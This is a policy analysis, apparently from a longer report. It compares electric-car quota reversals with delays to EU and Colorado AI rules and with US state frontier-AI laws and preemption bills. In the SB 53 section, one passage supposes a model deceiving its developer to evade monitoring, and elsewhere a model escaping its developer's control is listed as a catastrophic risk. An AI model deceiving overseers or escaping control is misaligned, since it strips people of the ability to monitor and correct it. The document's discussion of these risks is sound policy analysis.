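2019: credits = 0.012 × range in kilometers + 0.8, up to a maximum of 5

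2025: credits = 0.0034 × range in kilometers + 0.2, up to a maximum of 2.3

An electric car with a range of 400 kilometers earned 5 credits in 2019 and 1.56 in 2025. A company making 100,000 gasoline cars needed 10,000 credits in 2019, or 2,000 such electric cars. In 2025 it needed 38,000 credits, or about 24,400 electric cars, which would be about 20% of its total output. New energy vehicles made up about 5% of sales in China in 2019 and about half in 2025, so the market as a whole was well ahead of the rule in both years. The rule mainly put pressure on companies that lagged, including many joint ventures with foreign carmakers.

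Those companies resisted. In 2017 trade associations from the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea asked for more time, and China dropped a planned 8% target for 2018. In 2020 it also eased the rule for companies that sold efficient gasoline cars, such as hybrids. The government therefore responded to industry even under one-party rule, but a complete reversal was less likely because no opposition party could promise one.

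Money and industrial strategy probably mattered more. The Chinese government wanted to import less oil and to lead in a technology where foreign companies had no long head start. It subsidized buyers from 2009 to 2022, and for several years it in practice limited those subsidies to cars with batteries from approved suppliers, which excluded the big South Korean producers. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated total support for the industry at $230.9 billion between 2009 and 2023. BYD and the battery maker CATL grew and came to have a strong interest in keeping the policy, while foreign carmakers bore much of the cost of the quota.

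### Sales compared with targets

| Market | Official target | Electric share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, January to November 2026 | 33%, or about 25% after allowances | 27.2% |
| Canada | 20% for 2026, suspended | Around 10% in 2025, with plug-in hybrids |
| China, 2025 | 38% in credits, or about 20% of output in the example above | About half, with plug-in hybrids |
| Germany, October 2026 | No quota; EU emission limits apply | 37% |
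| France, October 2026 | No quota; EU emission limits apply | 41% |

The German and French figures come from the British committee's letter, as Allan reports it. They cover a single month in two of the EU's richer countries. Electric car sales and charging networks are much less developed in some other EU countries.

Only Canada's electric car sales were clearly below what its rule required. Electric cars made up about 15% of sales there in 2024, and their share fell after the federal rebate ran out of money in January 2025, much as American sales fell when a tax credit expired. Weak demand therefore explains Canada's pause well. It explains less in Britain, where companies are complying, and it does not explain why members of the European Parliament went further than the Commission while sales were rising quickly. However, the disputed targets in Britain and the EU are years away and much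 higher than current sales.

### Do elections explain the changes?

Electric car targets can be weakened or repealed without a change of party. In Britain, the Conservatives delayed a phase-out date that they had set themselves. Labour inherited their quota but came to power promising a stricter phase-out date than the one they had left. In Canada, the Liberals are repealing their own quota. In the EU, Ursula von der Leyen led both the Commission that proposed the 100% target and the one that proposed replacing it.

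The 2024 European election did make a difference. The Greens, who strongly supported the 2035 target, lost 18 seats, as the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe (2026) noted. But Parliament had approved the target in 2023 by 340 votes to 279, so even if opponents had won all 18 seats, the majority would have shrunk only from 61 to 25. Other parties' gains and losses mattered too. The center-right European People's Party had long wanted a looser rule, and it negotiated the November compromise with the Socialists and the liberal Renew group, both of which had mostly voted for the original target. Germany had also demanded an exception for carbon-neutral fuels before the election, when its government included the Greens.

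Elections can influence a government even if it stays in office. Sunak delayed the 2030 date two months after the Conservatives narrowly held a London seat by campaigning against charges on older, dirtier cars. Canada's opposition Conservatives had campaigned against the electric car quota. In both countries the governing party had also recently changed its leader, and Carney has dropped other Trudeau climate policies, including the consumer carbon price. A new leader of the same party can apparently abandon a rule almost as easily as a new party can. Fear of losing votes may have driven some of these decisions, but it is hard to separate from concern about jobs, because workers at threatened factories also vote.

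The changes outside the United States, however, have mostly been narrower. Britain has kept its 2035 target, and the EU proposals would still require a cut of almost 90%. The Trump administration repealed greenhouse gas limits and attacked the legal authority behind them. Support for a rule's purpose may therefore affect how far a government retreats more than whether it retreats. Canada partly contradicts this, since its government still wants more electric cars but is abolishing the whole quota.

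### Chinese competition, tariffs and lobbying

Cheaper Chinese cars have taken sales from established companies in Britain, where factories owned by Nissan, Toyota and BMW are running below capacity. But weakening an electric car quota may not help these companies much, because it would also let Chinese brands sell more hybrids and gasoline cars. Three Chinese-owned brands, BYD, MG and Jaecoo, sold about 256,000 cars in Britain in the first eleven months of 2026, according to New AutoMotive. Only 30% of those were electric, close to the 27% for the whole market. In Canada, Chinese competition can hardly explain the 2025 pause, because the country had charged a 100% tariff on Chinese-made electric cars since October 2024.

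American tariffs matter most in Canada, which exports most of the cars it builds to the United States. Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imported cars in April 2025, and Carney cited the pressure on the industry when he paused the quota five months later. Britain announced its new allowances within days of the tariff, but it had begun consulting on changes in December 2024, before Trump took office. The tariff probably made the British changes more urgent and easier for ministers to justify publicly.

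Carmakers lobbied in all four places, so lobbying alone cannot explain why the results differed. They were more persuasive in Britain because unions supported them and ministers feared losing factories. Euronews' *MEPs deal another blow to Green Deal with softer car emissions targets* (2026) attributes the European committee's vote to heavy pressure from the car industry and national governments. Foreign carmakers in China got a one-year delay, but the largest Chinese electric car and battery companies stood to gain from the quota. British, European and Canadian politicians mostly heard from domestic manufacturers who said the targets were costing them money, and the battery and charging companies that wanted to keep the targets employed far fewer people.

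## High-risk AI duties postponed in the EU and Colorado

The EU and Colorado both adopted broad AI laws in 2024, and neither put its main duties into force on time. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, days before most of them were due to start. Colorado postponed its law and then replaced it with a narrower one. The EU was also debating weaker car targets in those months. Carmakers knew how regulators would measure carbon dioxide emissions, but nobody had finished writing the tests for AI companies' duties.

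### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. One consists of stand-alone tools for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The other consists of AI that serves a safety function in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Companies that sell either kind must do the following:

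- Identify and reduce the system's risks throughout its life.
- Use suitable data to train and test it, and check that data for bias.
- Document how it works and make it log events automatically.
- Explain its limits to customers and design it so that people can oversee it.
- Make it accurate, secure and robust (reliable despite errors or attacks) to an "appropriate" level.
- Run a quality management system and assess the product against the law before selling it.

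The Act does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be or how to measure its accuracy. Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that it asks private standards bodies to write these standards, reviews the results and lists the acceptable ones in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following a listed standard complies with the duties that standard covers.

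Companies don't have to use the standards, but those that don't must prove compliance another way, without knowing what a regulator will accept. A standard for hiring tools could specify the error measure, the test data and the records to keep. The Commission's review checklist calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. The American airbag rule lost its deadline in 1972 because its test dummy met neither requirement.

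### How the standards fell behind

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee in June 2021, and the Commission sent them its first request for standards in 2023, before the Act was final. Euronews (2025) reported that the standards had been due in August 2025, a year before the main duties, but would not be ready until 2026.

The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, their level of technical detail and how they fitted together. It also decided against relying on an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, because it judged that the standard's aims and concept of risk differed too much from the Act's.

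A presentation published by the Council of the EU attributed the delay to technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Smith, who writes about AI standards, adds that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements. The presentation projected the first standards for the second half of 2026, although the duties were to start that August.

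In October 2025 the two bodies took emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a public consultation went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and put off dealing with any comments until the next edition. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The new target was the end of 2026.

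The first standard, on quality management, appeared in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it gained legal effect on October 14, when the Commission listed it. The standard covers how a company organizes and documents its work, which is easier to specify than how robust a system must be.

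### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed starting the high-risk duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by fixed final dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. They approved the amendments in June 2026, and these took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

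| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
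| Ban on "nudification" systems | None | December 2, 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is formally called, attributes the delay mainly to late standards and guidance and to the late creation of national authorities to enforce the duties.

Fixed dates avoid a weakness in the Commission's version. Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné argued that a deadline tied to an industry's readiness rewards delay, and in this case companies that would benefit from late standards could send experts to help write them. But lawmakers had just postponed a fixed date and could do so again.

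The delay also has a lasting effect, because the duties cover only systems that reach the market or change significantly in design after the new dates. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Software changes often, so many of these exemptions may be short, but they give companies a reason to avoid significant redesigns. The 1970 emission limits had a similar flaw because they covered only new cars.

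Some changes weakened the Act instead of delaying it. Companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. It also moved AI in machinery to a separate machinery law, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements that apply by August 2028.

### What the EU kept and what it added

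The National Law Review warned companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. The Act's general start date stayed at August 2, 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). On that day, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These rules had applied since August 2025. All developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

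The Omnibus even extended central enforcement. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can inspect offices, order access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

The ban on nudification covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such material. Selling a system without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, such as content filters or training the model to refuse, also breaks the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible.

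Several differences probably made these rules easier to keep or add. The Commission could enforce the model rules itself, while the high-risk duties needed working authorities in 27 countries. The model rules affect relatively few companies, which had already been subject to them for a year. Those companies could also use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show compliance. The code was ready on time, although it does not create a legal presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard does.

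The nudification ban didn't require a new standard or a new authority. The apps' victims were easy to identify, and few established companies would publicly defend the apps. Public anger, which had ended the American seat belt interlock requirement, favored this ban.

### How Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage a protected group. Users also had to run risk-management programs, assess each system's impact every year, notify the people affected, and let them correct their data and appeal decisions.

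Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on revisions in their regular 2025 session and only postponed the law to June 2026 in a special session, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department joined on its side. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to Compliance Hub, a compliance website. The legislature then passed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, by votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but they had started negotiating changes well before it.

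Colorado's new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programs and the impact assessments (Davis Polk, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*). It keeps requirements for notices, records, data correction and human review. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page says that the 2026 law repeals and reenacts the 2024 provisions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before then. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's suit. That suit challenged the 2024 law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced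 by Narrower Statute* (2026) said it could still delay the new one. As of early December 2026, neither the old duties nor the new ones are in force.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, to delay the duties until at least twelve months after the state publishes its final rules. The attorney general's October draft kept the January date, but the office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions. A new attorney general will soon make those decisions. Jena Griswold won the November election for the office, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*.

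The legislature that removed the broad duties also passed a narrow law on chatbots, which takes effect on the same day. Operators must estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a procedure for users at risk of suicide. Like the EU, Colorado relaxed general duties on many businesses while adding specific protections that few people would oppose.

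### Necessary repair or successful lobbying

The EU's delay can be read as lawmakers correcting a deadline they had set before anyone knew how to measure compliance, and there is strong evidence for this reading. The Commission had found serious gaps in the draft standards nine months before it proposed the delay. It also kept pressing for what CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* called the "long-overdue standards". If the duties had started in August 2026, companies would have had no listed standard to follow and, in some countries, no authority to ask.

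The other reading is that industry slowed the standards and then used their lateness to win a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, but admitted that it had no official statistics and that experts' employers were confidential. On November 25, 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

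Even if companies did dominate the committee, that would not show that they slowed its work. Large companies also wanted the legal certainty that standards provide, and the documented causes are enough to explain the delay. But the committee's confidentiality rules make it hard to rule out deliberate delay.

Late standards explain only part of what the EU did. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not plan to. Lawmakers also postponed the quality management duty to December 2027 or later, although its standard was nearly finished when they voted. They loosened the duty on staff knowledge too, which late standards did not require. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes the machinery exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The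 need to repair the law better explains some of the delay, but political pressure probably helps explain why so much else changed.

Missing standards explain much less of the postponement in Colorado. The 2024 law let companies base their risk programs on existing frameworks, including the ISO/IEC 42001 standard that the Commission had found unsuitable for the EU. Opponents mainly objected to cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid doing business in the state. That prediction remains untested because the law never took effect.

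### How far these rules force technology

Most of the duties in both laws are procedural. A company can keep records, assess risks or notify a job applicant without inventing anything, although this costs money. Colorado's duty of reasonable care didn't require invention either, since it is hard to call a company careless for not using a method that doesn't exist. The nudification ban also doesn't seem to require new technology. It refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" abuse, but its introductory text accepts state-of-the-art measures that sufficiently reduce the risk.

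The EU's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity come closer to technology-forcing. The Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk duties address, and no accepted test can show how a system built on a large model will behave in every situation. A company might therefore have to develop both a more reliable system and a way to prove its reliability. In the airbag case, the court did not let regulators leave the testing method to carmakers.

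How much invention the EU will demand depends on how high the unfinished standards set "appropriate" robustness. If they set it at the level that good systems already reach, existing technology will be enough to comply. If they set it higher, companies will have to develop new technology by December 2027, or by August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

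## US frontier AI laws and the fight over federal preemption

The EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's law cover AI tools used in sensitive decisions. Three other US states regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California enacted Senate Bill (SB) 53 in September 2025, New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three laws require less than SB 1047 would have, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Republicans in Congress and President Trump have tried several times to override state AI laws, but none of the federal proposals described here had become law by early December 2026.

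### What California's vetoed bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety protocol before training began, be able to shut the model down fully, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms.

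Support for California's SB 1047 shrank as companies lobbied against it. The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). In August 2024 the Senate passed the bill again, by 30 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models.

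Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that state legislators had turned to transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

### What passed instead

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

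New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with California's and cut the fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Like Colorado, New York weakened its law before companies had to comply with it.

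Illinois copied most of its law from the other two states but added a requirement for yearly independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the penalties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the start dates.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
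|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
| Main duties | Shutdown capability, safety protocol, reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents |
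| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | January 2025, audits later | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |

### Which duties demand new safety technology

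SB 1047 came closest to technology forcing. Its requirement that developers be able to shut down the copies they control called mostly for ordinary engineering. But nobody had a reliable way to show that a very capable model posed no unreasonable risk, so a developer might have had to invent one or hold the model back. How much developers had to invent would have depended on how courts interpreted "reasonable care".

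The laws that passed mostly require disclosure. The duty to follow a published framework has more force, because a company can be fined for breaking its own promises. But the company chooses those promises, and under SB 53 it can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that promises a difficult safeguard takes on more legal risk than one that promises only what it already does. This gives companies a reason to hold back, as the ratchet effect does.

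SB 53's reporting duty has a related weakness. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering the incident. But the law sets no minimum standard for detecting such deception, so a company with poor monitoring might have fewer incidents to report than a careful one.

In Illinois, auditors will check whether companies follow the standards they set for themselves, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). It is easier for an auditor to confirm that a company ran a promised test than to confirm that the test would have revealed a danger. Audits should make it harder for companies to ignore their standards, but they do not make those standards stricter.

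The fines are also small compared with the cost of safety work. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Pillsbury (2024) gives SB 1047's maximum as 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would have been $100 million for a $1 billion model. Under SB 53, a safeguard that costs more than $1 million would not pay for itself by avoiding one fine, even if the law were certain to last. Developers may still have good reasons to comply, because publicity, lawsuits and whistleblowers can also hurt those that break the law.

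### An executive order that lasted less than 15 months

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reports had to cover the developers' safety tests and how they protected the models from theft. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense.

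Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He needed no vote, public comment period or new evidence. By comparison, his administration took 20 months to weaken the fuel economy standards through rulemaking.

Parts of the order's approach lasted longer. SB 1047 drew on its concepts, as Inside Global Tech noted, and the later state laws kept its 10²⁶ threshold. The Commerce Department kept the AI safety institute it had set up to help carry out the order, but changed its name and priorities. In 2026 Trump signed his own order on AI safety and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). His successor could revoke it just as quickly.

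### Why states need no waiver for AI laws

California needs a federal waiver for its car standards because the Clean Air Act preempts them. Congress has passed no comparable law on AI safety, so states can rely on their general power to protect residents' health and safety, without a federal agency's permission.

In 2025, Congress used the Congressional Review Act to overturn the federal waivers that California needed for its car rules. State AI laws don't need a waiver, so Congress can't use that method against them and would have to pass a new law to override them. That usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, except in a budget bill, whose provisions must mainly concern federal spending or revenue.

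But states also have no guaranteed exception from federal preemption. The Clean Air Act gives California the right to request a waiver, whereas a federal AI law could displace all state rules at once. SB 53 allows for this by excluding anything that federal law preempts.

SB 53 provides for a federal rule that leaves state law in place. California's emergency services office may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then follow that standard instead, and breaking it counts as a violation of California law. If the federal standard is later weakened so that it is no longer substantially equivalent, the office must withdraw the designation, and the state's reporting duty applies again. This would preserve incident reporting if a new president weakened the federal standard, as long as Congress had not preempted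 the state requirement.

Companies can also challenge state laws under the Constitution. They might argue that a law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, but the Supreme Court made such cases harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules for pork produced mostly in other states. A free speech claim may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. Courts may treat reports about whether a product could help cause mass deaths differently, because they are closer to ordinary safety disclosures. Still, the shift toward requiring transparency made AI laws easier to pass but exposed them to a free speech objection that a shutdown requirement would largely have avoided.

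### Failed attempts to block state laws in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, without creating a national safety standard to replace them. Senators tied the ban to broadband funding to meet the budget rules, but on July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Three days later Trump signed the rest of the bill, which set the fine for violating fuel economy standards at zero.

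The vote overstates opposition to preemption. Ted Cruz, the Senate's main supporter of the ban, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They wanted to use the annual defense bill but dropped the idea in December (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

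Trump then signed an executive order on December 11 directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. A leaked draft of the order had criticized SB 53 as burdensome and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*.

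An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. The president needs Congress, a court, or an agency that Congress has given the power to do so. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, but state attorneys general disputed the commission's authority to preempt their laws. The order also left states unsure whether they would lose broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in April 2026. But New York and Illinois still enacted their frontier laws after the order.

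### Federal bills in 2026

The proposals of 2026 differ from the failed ban because they would pair preemption with federal duties.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing most AI laws | None |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Three-year ban on regulating model development, but not use | Requirements for frontier developers |
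| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork | Risk assessments, audits and incident reports |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Would override state AI laws; no text published | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Would override laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Outside evaluation; courts could block models |

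Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best federal framework yet but opposed passing it as written because it wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the provisions on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

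In the Senate, Cruz, majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar are negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan that would let the government stop a model's release and let the company then challenge the decision in court.

A draft bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would reverse that order. Before suspending a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, using the same thresholds for deaths and damage as California. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Developers could pay their own evaluators,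 who would register with Commerce but not need a license.

Whether the government should block a model first or go to court first depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as did the EPA's choice about suspending the 1970 emission limits. Suppose a month's delay costs $100 million and a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in harm. The government should then block any model it thinks more than about 9% likely to be dangerous (100/1,100). A court that required proof of imminent catastrophe would probably demand far more certainty. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, makes a similar argument without the arithmetic. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he argues that the government should act first and argue afterward because some AI mistakes cannot be undone.

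Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. The calculation leaves out the danger that an official could threaten a block to punish a company for political reasons. But Cimino agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never use the power.

The preemption wording in Anthropic's draft was another problem. The three state laws mainly cover disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and the draft would have overridden Illinois's audit requirement before any audits began. The draft left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. Cimino said the company would revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model, which SB 1047 had also covered.

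The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### The case for one national rule and for state laws

Supporters of a national rule, including Trump, argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different laws. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make the same argument, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Complying with several sets of rules does cost money, but the existing frontier laws are so similar that the extra cost is probably small. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard. New York and Illinois chose to stay close to California's AI law, but a fourth state could still choose something quite different. With car rules, the Clean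 Air Act requires states that follow California to copy its rules exactly.

The interstate argument is stronger. Developers train one model for the whole country, so a California law affects people who cannot vote in California. A disaster would also spread beyond one state. Both points support a federal safety standard, but not blocking state laws when none exists.

State legislators and their supporters point to federal inaction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year ban in a June 2025 *New York Times* essay and asked Congress for transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Several Republican governors also opposed preemption, although their party's president wanted it.

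States can also try out different rules. Illinois may show whether yearly audits are practical, much as California tested emission controls before the rest of the country adopted them. But researchers have less to compare with AI, because people in California and Texas use the same models, while cars sold in California could be cleaner than those sold in Texas. Researchers can learn from Illinois what audits cost and what they find, but comparing Illinois with other states will not show whether audits prevented harm.

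Some proposals combine the two approaches. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would stop states from passing certain AI laws, including disclosure mandates, for three years. General laws on consumer protection and civil rights would still apply, and the federal duties would continue after the ban expired. If the federal government stopped enforcing those duties, states could legislate again.

### How companies' positions changed

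OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators made some of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI later sued to stop Colorado's law.

SB 53 required less and won more industry support. Anthropic endorsed it in 2025, and legislators noted in the law that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that already publishes a framework loses little from a law requiring one, and its competitors then have to publish one too. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state rules.

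Critics saw Anthropic's 2026 draft as a retreat. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put the company's business interests ahead of safety. Cimino answered that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. That condition had not changed, but critics reasonably doubted that the draft met it. A spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) called the draft's contents "sensible policies". Amodei proposed broader federal powers in November.

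Both sides have spent heavily on politics. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. In late 2025, *Forbes* described a $150 million lobbying fight over state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Opponents of regulation spent more but did not get preemption through Congress, so money alone has not decided the outcome.

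By 2026 state politicians saw little risk in voting for frontier AI rules. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to NBC News figures cited by the blog anintent.pages.dev (2026). SB 1047 passed by narrower margins, but the comparison is imperfect because the Illinois law demanded less and met less opposition. Mowshowitz thinks power has shifted toward people who want stricter rules, now that real incidents have replaced hypothetical ones. He wants stricter rules himself, but Anthropic's quick promise to rewrite its draft suggests that criticism from this group had some influence.

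## What separates the rules that lasted from those that were reversed

Only California's frontier AI law is in force so far, and leading developers were already doing much of what it requires. Many of the vehicle rules required products that did not exist or did not sell, so they are a harder test of what keeps a rule in place. Product readiness, legal form, elections and industry opposition each explain why some of those rules lasted or were reversed, but none explains every case.

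### The cases compared

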